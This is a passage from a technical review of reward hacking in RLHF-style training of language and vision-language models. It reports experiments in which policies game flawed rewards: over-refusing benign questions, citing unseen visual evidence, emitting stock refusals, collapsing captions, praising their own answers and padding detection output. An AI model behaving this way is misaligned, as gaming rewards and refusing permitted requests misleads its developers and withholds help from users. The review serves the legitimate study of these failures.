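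The outcome depends only on the size of the error divided by $\beta$. Halving the error therefore protects this answer as much as doubling $\beta$ would, without weakening the corrections that the reward model gets right.

### Over-optimisation in text models

Researchers had often noticed that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse, but measuring the effect with human labels was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

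The team then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward went on rising. This is over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A developer who knew both constants could stop at the peak, but estimating them requires a trusted measure of quality.

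Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

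They also show that simple random noise can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy reward. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows more common in high-scoring answers. A preference for invented detail would be one example, because training makes answers with invented detail more frequent.

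DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

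$$\text{gain} \le s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

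They tested this on text with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula. The theory also assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, which is false when annotators make the same mistakes.

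### Training vision-language models on faulty rewards

The most detailed study with images is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 preprint by Yao, Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on rewards with known weaknesses. Most of their experiments use safety questions, where the model is given an image and a request and must either answer or refuse. A smaller set uses questions about charts.

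The safety questions came from existing benchmarks. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, sorted them by risk and wrote the reference answers. The team labeled questions with no risk benign, those with high risk risky, and everything in between ambiguous. The main training set has 649 clear cases and the matching test set has 320.

Each model first learned from example answers and then trained with GRPO on one of three rewards:

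- The **outcome-only reward** depends on the risk label and on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a benign one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
- The **answer-aware reward** adds up to 3 points for using the words of the reference answer and gives less weight to the decision to refuse.
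- The **evidence-aware reward** also gives points for naming things on a written list of the image's contents. It subtracts points for words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference.

All three subtract 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 points for answers longer than five words.

These formulas explain much of what followed. With the outcome-only reward, a model that can't tell whether a question is risky scores higher on average by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of risk at more than one in three. For a benign question, any text without a refusal phrase counts as an answer. Six irrelevant words score 1.54 points, while a correct 60-word answer scores 1.00.

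The answer-aware reward gives less credit for irrelevant text, but it still doesn't use the image. If the reference is "There is a bowl of apples on the table", then "There is a bowl of apples and a knife on the table" contains all of its words and gets the full 3 points. The three extra words that add the invented knife reduce the reward by 0.03 points.

### How the study measured hacking

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the policies, judged their answers using the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. It labelled an answer as hacking if, for example, it was generic or irrelevant, or refused a request when the reference answer did not. The reward hacking rate is the share of answers with this label.

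A second measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, is the share of hacked answers among only the questions where the model's reward rose after reinforcement learning. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and the reward rose on 50 questions, 30 of which now have hacked answers. The hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, so hacks are more common where the reward rose than across all the questions.

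The judge, which the study calls the "oracle", also scored the answers from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. The reward–oracle gap is the average change in this score. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell.

The table gives the hacking rates on clear cases, in percent:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
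|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the outcome-only reward less, perhaps because they better distinguish benign requests from risky ones and so have less reason to refuse when in doubt. But even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were worse than before reinforcement learning, and the average score fell by 0.64 points. At 2 billion parameters, the average score fell by 0.98 points while the reward kept rising.

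With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose by 0.01 to 0.48 points at every size, but 26% to 42% of individual answers got worse. Some answers would score lower even without training, because two answers sampled from the same model can get different scores.

Yao and colleagues report that the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate in several settings, at both 2 and 32 billion parameters. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. The measure alone doesn't prove this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer to the same question was also a hack. The drop in average score under the outcome-only reward is better evidence, because it is measured on the same model before and after training.

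Humans did not check the judge's labels on a large scale, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may reflect the judge's biases. The differences between rewards at 2 billion parameters are large enough that modest judging errors probably wouldn't reverse them unless the errors favoured one reward.

The result was similar on the chart questions. A reward for following the required format grew to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy grew to only 1.1 times.

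### Ambiguous questions

Adding ambiguous questions to the training and test data raised the hacking rate. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. About a third of the new test set was ambiguous. If the smaller model hacked as often as before on the clear questions, it hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous ones.

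Yao and colleagues blame the design of the reward rather than the difficulty of the questions. This is convincing for the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, although the reference answers respond to such questions and add a short safety note. A model that maximises this reward will therefore often do what the judge counts as hacking.

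The answer-aware reward doesn't have this fault, because it gives 0.5 for answering an ambiguous question and −0.2 for refusing. The hacking rate still rose by 5.1 points at 2 billion parameters and by 3.3 to 5.0 points at the other sizes. The difficulty of judging risk probably explains part of the increase, since a model that can't judge it accurately will make more mistakes under any reward.

### Three kinds of reward hacking

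Yao and colleagues sort the failures by which part of the answer has gone wrong.

In **decision hacking**, the model wrongly answers or refuses because doing so gets a higher reward on average. For example, a user might send a photograph of a kitchen and ask how to store the knives safely. A model trained on the outcome-only reward may refuse, since refusing loses little reward if the question is benign and gains a lot if it is risky.

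In **evidence hacking**, the model's decision or final answer may be right, but the model supports it with visual details it hasn't checked. In the study's main example, the trained model answers a question about a chart correctly and earns a high reward, but the evidence it cites isn't in the chart. A user who relied on the explanation would be misinformed about what the chart shows.

In **reward-form hacking**, the model settles on wording that scores well whatever the input. Yao and colleagues provoked this with an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also penalised answers of more than 15 words. Models increasingly gave short refusals, including to harmless questions.

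One answer can belong to more than one group. For example, a model might refuse a harmless request with a stock phrase and then list objects from the image because doing so earns points for evidence.

### Does checking visual evidence help?

On the safety questions, the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with the evidence-aware reward than with the answer-aware reward at every model size. The evidence-aware reward should have reduced hacking, because it penalises invented objects. In the kitchen example, it would lower the score for mentioning the knife if the list of the image's contents didn't include one.

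The reward counts words without checking how the answer uses them, so "The bowl is on the table" and "The table is on the bowl" score the same. A model can also earn points by listing objects. Refusing a benign question loses 0.75 points, and naming everything on the reward's list earns up to 0.75, so a refusal that also names enough of those items could make up for most of its penalty.

Yao and colleagues then tried a different check on the chart questions, using Qwen3-VL-235B during training to judge whether the image supported the answer's claims. This time, adding evidence to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the method of checking it is reliable.

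The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. The experiment used the keyword check on safety questions and the model judge on chart questions, so the task changed along with the verifier. Rewarding evidence may suit charts better, because most chart questions depend on details a model can read off the image, while safety questions also depend on what the user wants.

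Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge that set part of the reward for the chart questions, and it also measured the hacking rate. A policy trained on its judgments may have learned to produce evidence that it accepts, whether or not the evidence is right. The judge's mistakes would then make the measured hacking rate lower than the real one.

The differences are also small. At 2 billion parameters, the increase on safety questions is about seven answers out of 320, which could be due to chance. The results go in the same direction at all four model sizes, which makes chance less likely, but the tests share the same questions, so they aren't independent. A better experiment would use both checks on both tasks and have people, or at least a different model, judge the answers.

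### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao and colleagues also used the extreme reward to compare three training algorithms on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples a group of answers, as GRPO does, but calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other answers, without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule.

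The hacking rate was between 48% and 53% with GRPO and 67% or 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 48.5% and then 45.5% as the models grew. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO and GRPO were about equally resistant to hacking, while RLOO made 86.1% of the answers to benign questions worse.

Yao and colleagues think GRPO resisted better because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns 5 points for the exact refusal and the other seven earn −1. RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.6. If the refusal earned 50 points instead, its advantage would be 51 with RLOO and still 2.6 with GRPO. (The first section described the opposite effect of the same rule, which magnifies differences when all the rewards are close together.)

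Normalisation may not be the whole explanation. The RLOO runs also included the KL penalty in the reward, and common optimisers cancel much of any constant difference in scale.

The comparison is also little help in choosing an algorithm for ordinary training. The only way to do well on this reward is to hack it, so an algorithm that learns more slowly will look more robust, but it would also take longer to learn from a good reward. GRPO's reward did rise the most slowly at 2 billion parameters, and more training might have closed the gap.

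### Rewards that don't depend on the image

Some reward errors matter only when the input includes an image. Suppose a reward model ignores photographs and always scores "three dogs" higher than "two dogs" by 1. The policy starts with 80% accuracy on both photographs of two dogs and photographs of three. With $\beta = 0.5$, its accuracy at the optimum rises to 97% on photographs of three dogs and falls to 35% on photographs of two. If both are equally common, overall accuracy drops from 80% to 66%, but a developer who tested only on photographs of three dogs would see a large improvement.

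*PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure image-unconditional reward hacking. It is the same problem that *mDPO* called unconditional preference, described in terms of the reward.

Their remedy is to use rewards that measure how far an answer is from the correct one. To locate an object in an image, the model gives the corners of a box around it. The reward is the area this box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For reading a page of text, the reward depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the answer into the correct text.

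For each question, the policy writes 20 answers. DPO would use only two of them, but PerPO trains on every pair of answers with different rewards:

$$-\sum_{\hat R_i > \hat R_j} w_{ij} \log \sigma\big(\beta (R_i - R_j)\big), \qquad w_{ij} \propto (\hat R_i - \hat R_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the measured reward of answer $i$, and $R_i$ is the log of how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. The weight $w_{ij}$ makes a pair count more when one answer is much closer to the truth than the other. Zhu and colleagues got the best results with $\gamma = 0.5$.

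On RefCOCOg, a test of locating objects from descriptions, PerPO raised LLaVA 1.5's score from 49.3 to 59.6, compared with 55.1 for DPO. PerPO's effect on hallucinations varied by model. On MMHal-Bench, the share of LLaVA 1.5's answers that contained a hallucination rose from 54% to 57% with PerPO and to 62% with DPO. For two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, PerPO lowered the share by 2 and 4 points.

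To show that PerPO reduces the hacking, Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models with and without images. Performance fell more for the PerPO model than for the DPO model when the image was removed, which they take as a sign that the PerPO model relies more on the image. But a model that is better at locating objects can also lose more performance without the image, so the larger drop could simply reflect greater skill.

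DPO and PerPO used the same measured rewards in this comparison, so it can show the benefit of training on all 20 answers, but not whether an accurate reward prevents a policy from ignoring the image. Testing that would require training the same policy with the same algorithm on a second reward that doesn't use the image.

### What carries over to RLHF

Yao and colleagues don't call their own experiments RLHF because their rewards are automated and don't come from human preferences, but they argue that the same mismatch arises with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that human preferences, AI labels and rule-based checks all reduce a complicated goal to a simpler score, and that different answers can get the same score even when only one is good.

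The formula for the optimal policy depends on the reward but not on its source, so a 1-point error has the same effect whether it comes from a keyword rule or a model trained on human comparisons.

The hacking rates don't apply to learned reward models. Yao and colleagues chose rewards with obvious loopholes, and a reward model that sees the image and has learned from thousands of comparisons should be harder to exploit than a list of refusal phrases. But its loopholes are also harder to find. A person can predict from the formula for the outcome-only reward that models will refuse too often, but can't make such predictions by reading a neural network's weights. Developers may learn what a reward model overrates only after a policy has started to produce it, as happened with long answers in LLaVA-RLHF.

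*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports two such cases from training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to write detailed image captions. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward, a learned reward model, scored the captions. They grew shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". The paper attributes this to UnifiedReward's training on many captions from image-generation datasets, which tend to be short and to mention only the main objects.

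In another run, with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions changed in the opposite direction. The policy learned to write long passages that scored highly with the judge but had little to do with the image.

To measure caption quality, the team had a text-only model answer questions about each image from its caption alone. Averaged over 11 sets of questions, accuracy was 39.9% before GRPO, 38.4% after GRPO with UnifiedReward, and 42.5% after GRPO with the untrained judge. The drop with UnifiedReward is surprisingly small for captions that had shrunk to a single word. Accuracy on chart questions was still 54.9%, which would be hard to reach without a description of the chart. The UnifiedReward score may therefore come from a point in training before the collapse.

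The long captions may still have contained invented details despite the rise to 42.5%. A longer caption is more likely to include the fact needed to answer a question, and a false statement lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong answer. Training against a biased judge made the captions more useful overall by this measure, but they might well have been worse by one that counted unsupported statements.

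A generative judge can have weaknesses that a keyword rule doesn't. *Generative RLHF-V* reports that policies that overfit to its judge learned to praise their own answers, which earned high rewards. Self-praise adds no information about the image, so a judge that scored only whether the answer's claims were true would not reward it.

In all these cases, people or other models had to judge how good the answers really were. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a control task, where the environment records whether the agent has succeeded. A vision-language model classified each of the agent's attempts at an assembly task as a success or failure, and these classifications were the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The vision-language model often signaled success too early, and the agent learned to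 reach the states that triggered these false signals.

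## Can rule-checked rewards replace learned reward models?

The failures in the previous section started with incorrect rewards for answers. Many questions about images have a known answer, so a fixed rule can set the reward. The rule needs no preference pairs and takes almost no compute. For mathematics, counting and locating objects, it seems developers could do without learned reward models.

### How a rule scores an answer

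The simplest rule is answer matching. The policy is prompted to put its final answer in a set place, such as between two tags. A program extracts this answer and compares it with the stored reference answer, usually giving 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.

Locating an object calls for partial credit, because two people who draw a box around the same dog will rarely choose exactly the same corners. The usual measure, which PerPO also used, is intersection over union (IoU):

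$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

Suppose the correct box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the policy draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the reward is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. This reward discourages drawing a huge box to be safe, because a box around a whole image of 400 by 300 pixels would contain the dog but score only 10,000 / 120,000, or 0.08.

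In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. The training phrases described objects by their appearance or position. They then tested the model on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object also takes some general knowledge, such as how to recognise a goalkeeper. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 54.8%. The gains were smaller on questions like those in training (from 88.7% to 90.6% on RefCOCO, for example). They also mention R1-V, a project that used GRPO on counting tasks to train a 3-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one.

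### A detection reward with a loophole

Shen and colleagues had more trouble with object detection, where the model has to find every object of several named kinds. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the model finds real objects and normally falls when it draws false boxes. They computed it with the official evaluation code for COCO, a widely used image dataset.

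That code skips any kind of object that isn't in the image, and the training prompts deliberately named some absent objects. If a prompt asked for dogs and bicycles and the photograph showed only dogs, the policy could draw any number of bicycle boxes without penalty. It learned to list everything the prompt named, often repeating the same box several times, and its answers grew much longer. On a test that counted all 80 kinds of object, its mAP fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after.

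The fix was to multiply the reward by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of real objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right).$$

A policy that draws 12 boxes for three real objects keeps only a quarter of its reward. With this penalty, mAP rose to 21.1, compared with 18.5 from supervised fine-tuning. The policy also began identifying which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

This is reward hacking without a learned reward model. The team could trace it to the logic of the evaluation code and correct it with a short formula, but the new formula depends on complete annotations. If the annotators marked only three of four dogs, a policy that found all four would lose a quarter of its reward.

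An accurate rule also doesn't guarantee a better model. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO, whose queries are mostly single words such as "car", mAP fell from 14.2 to 12.6. Training instead on a dataset with full descriptions of the objects to find raised mAP to 21.1.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Answer matching checks only the final answer. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to count the horses in a photograph of a pasture. The model correctly answers "four", but it misses a horse on the far left and counts one that doesn't exist, supposedly half hidden by a fence in the lower right corner.

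Suppose four of eight answers to this question say "four", and one of those four includes the invented horse in its count. GRPO gives all four an advantage of +1, so training makes the answer with the invented horse more probable, along with the three that don't include it.

Lu and colleagues estimate how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning. During one pass through their training data, the policy wrote about 230,000 answers. In 8.9% of them, the final answer was right but two large models judged the reasoning to be wrong. These made up about 15% of all correct answers.

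Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute part of the problem to rewarding a long answer only once, at the end, which doesn't show which steps deserved the reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards encourage models to guess and to invent reasoning that fits the result.

Rule-checked rewards can still favour reading the image over guessing. With one point for a correct answer, a policy that guesses at random among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while one that reads the image and is right 80% of the time earns 0.8. This incentive disappears if the policy can predict the answer just as well from the question's wording, which is the same text-only shortcut that arises with preference labels.

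Some evidence suggests that answer matching improves reasoning more than perception. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and sorted its mistakes on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Errors in logic and calculation fell substantially, but errors in reading the diagrams hardly changed.

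### A video model that ignores the order of events

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (June 2026) tracked how a shortcut develops during training. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both images and video, trained with GRPO to answer questions about videos. Xu tested it on 640 other five-option questions about the order of actions and events. The policy answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with the frames shuffled. Xu treated identical answers as a sign that the policy wasn't following the video.

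Before training had much effect, the policy gave the same answer on 75% to 78% of questions. Between about steps 16 and 24, that share rose sharply towards 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $f$ is 1 if it follows the required format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the levels at which the runs settled. The last column follows from the two before it:

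| Penalty strength λ | Same answer after shuffling | Correct | Correct and same | Correct and different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

A stronger penalty made the policy more sensitive to the order of the frames, but also less accurate. Xu attributes the drop to the penalty removing accuracy that had come from the shortcut. Another possible reason is the reward formula. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If a question can be answered from a single frame, the policy therefore gets more reward for answering it wrong. The figures fit this explanation. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the share of answers that were correct and unaffected by shuffling fell by 40 percentage points, while the share that were correct and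 depended on the order rose by only 13 and the share that were wrong rose by 27.

The effect did reverse in one run. With $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the share of unchanged answers first rose to about 89% and then fell to 67%, lower than before training. Xu also added the same penalty to the unpenalised run at three points, for 50 steps each. The share fell to 60% when the penalty started before the sharp rise, reached 74% to 78% when it started during the rise, and stayed between 78% and 88% when it started afterward. Xu concludes that early intervention works best.

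That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The run that reached 89% had the penalty from the start, and the shortcut still formed. With only one run for each setting, some of the difference may be chance. Fifty steps may also be too few to undo the shortcut, since reversing it took longer in the other run.

The title overstates what the experiment measured. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model that recognises a football match from one frame is still using the video, even if it ignores the order of events. The penalty also uses the same shuffling test as the measurement, so training directly targeted the score in the table. A different test, such as swapping in another video, would better show whether the model had learned to use the video. Xu describes the work as a case study of one model.

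### Checking more than the final answer

Several teams have kept the answer key and added a second check on what the model saw or how it reasoned.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, tests whether the policy can read the image before training it on the main question. For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the image with short answers, such as a number or a label. The policy goes through the checklist five times, and a rule marks the replies. If all of them are wrong, training skips the main question. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues multiply the advantage of each answer to the main question by

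$$\min(p,\ 0.5),$$

where $p$ is the share of checklist replies that were right. The policy also trains on the checklist itself.

PEARL can therefore hold back training on a geometry problem whose diagram the policy can't read, where a correct answer is probably luck. It can't pick out the lucky answers to a particular question, because every answer to that question gets the same multiplier. The policy also answers the checklist separately from solving the problem, so it may read the diagram correctly for the checklist and still invent details in its solution. Developers also have to trust GPT-4.1's checklist, because if GPT-4.1 misread the diagram, the policy would lose reward for reading it correctly.

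Training on the checklist raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 45.8%. Skipping and reweighting questions added another 1.2 points, and the rest of the gain came from changing the data filter and dropping the KL penalty. A longer checklist based on detailed captions reached 45.5%, compared with 47.9% for the short one tied to each question.

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards image descriptions without using an outside model. The model being trained first describes the image, then writes its reasoning and answer. In a second pass, the same model gets the question and the description but not the image. If it still reaches the right answer, the description earns a reward. This catches descriptions that leave out something the answer depends on. The extra training time is modest. A short run with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary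 GRPO.

But a false description can pass this test. If the description of the pasture lists three real horses and an invented one, a reader without the photograph will count four and be marked right. A description that included the answer would also pass, and any description would pass if the question could be answered from its own wording. Developers therefore have to assume that a description is accurate whenever it leads to the stored answer.

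Li and colleagues report that Vision-SR1 improves visual reasoning and reduces hallucinations. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Vision-SR1 averaged higher than ordinary GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model (37.2% versus 34.8%) but lower with a 7-billion-parameter model (42.1% versus 44.2%). Their comparison isn't decisive because they have a competing method.

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds a task in which the model gets a question, its answer and two similar images, and learns to choose the image that supports the answer. The second image is similar in purpose to *mDPO*'s altered copies. It is either an edited copy of the first or a similar picture found by search, and someone has to make sure that it doesn't support the answer. The task is also separate from the model's own solutions, so it doesn't check them for invented details.

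#### Judges with solutions or criteria

Lu and colleagues went back to a learned judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, but gave it a complete reference solution. The judge could then reject answers like the one with the invented horse.

To test it, they collected responses that had a correct result but that this judge had rejected, and kept those that Qwen3-VL-235B also rejected. People checked 1,000 of these and found errors in 95.8%. On 30,000 such responses, the 32-billion-parameter judge spotted the error 46% of the time without a reference, 50% with the final answer and 82% with the full solution.

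The comparison favours the full solution, because the judge already had one when it selected the test answers, so any flawed answers it missed were left out. The figures also don't measure how often the judge rejects sound reasoning. The judge had rejected all of these answers before, so accepting 18% of them the second time suggests that its verdicts aren't very stable.

Training experiments provide better evidence. When Lu and colleagues gave the judge only the final answer, the policy's average on eight benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. They also fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, then replaced 30% of these with answers whose reasoning was flawed. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on WeMath and rose slightly on one perception benchmark. By these measures, flawed reasoning does some harm, but not a great deal.

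The method depends heavily on Qwen3-VL-32B, which also generated solutions for the training questions and chose the best one for each as the reference. Developers therefore have to trust its solutions as well as its verdicts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, give their judge a rubric, meaning a list of criteria. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 20, and the team kept six that apply to nearly all questions. Four cover basics, such as whether the answer picks out the relevant part of the image. The other two ask whether each step follows from the last and whether the conclusions rest on visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-235B checks the criteria, and the reward is

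$$0.7 \times \text{answer correct} + 0.3 \times \text{rubric score}.$$

A correct answer that fails every criterion earns 0.7, and a wrong answer that meets them all earns 0.3. A correct answer therefore always outscores a wrong one, and among correct answers, sounder reasoning earns more. At first, only the basic criteria count. The other two gain weight once the policy has met at least 90% of the basic ones for 20 steps in a row.

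This schedule mattered more than the rubric itself. Averaging all six criteria raised accuracy from 57.1% to 57.6%, while introducing them in stages raised it to 60.1%. The balance between the rule and the rubric also made a large difference. With equal weights, accuracy on counting fell from 85.5% to 79.0%. With only 10% of the weight on the rubric, accuracy on WeMath fell from 71.5% to 53.8%, below its level before training. This drop is hard to explain by the weight alone, because training without any rubric improved the model on average, so results may vary considerably between runs. The rubric can catch contradictions and unsupported claims only if the judge can detect the relevant details itself.

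The next table compares average accuracy in percent before training, after training on final answers alone, and with each team's full method. Each team used its own benchmarks, so the rows can't be compared with one another:

| Method | Before | Final answers only (GRPO) | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| RuCL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| ContextRL, perception, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
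| ContextRL, reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 58.2 | 62.4 |

Rewarding final answers accounts for more than half of the improvement in three of the four rows. This result may depend on the starting model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B with the same settings, GRPO lowered its average from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%.

These benchmarks mostly score the final answer too. They can show that a second check leads to more correct answers, but a model that still invented a horse and answered "four" would be marked correct. Zhang and colleagues did examine error types on WeMath, and found that PEARL reduced mistakes in both perception and reasoning.

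### Answers without a key

Suppose a user asks for a description of a kitchen for someone who can't see it. Good answers may differ in what they mention, in what order and at what length, so a program can't grade them by checking whether they match one stored description. Rewarding shared words doesn't work either. In the previous section, a description earned full points that way even though it included an invented knife.

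A rule can still check parts of such an answer. CHAIR, for instance, can find objects mentioned in a description that aren't in the photograph, but it doesn't penalise vague descriptions. Checking each claim separately, as RLAIF-V does, covers more than objects, but photographs seldom come with annotations that cover every possible claim, so a model usually has to do the checking.

Helpfulness and tone are even harder to measure with rules, because whether an explanation is clear or a refusal polite depends on the reader. Pan and colleagues regard RLHF as effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to reasoning, which has to meet stricter standards. Developers such as StepFun make a similar division, using a separate RLHF stage for open-ended prompts.

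Training on checkable questions might still improve open-ended answers indirectly, because a model that counts and reads diagrams more accurately may make up fewer details. The averages in the table don't show whether this happens, since they come from questions with known answers. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on rule-checked rewards alone and then have people check its open-ended descriptions against the photographs.
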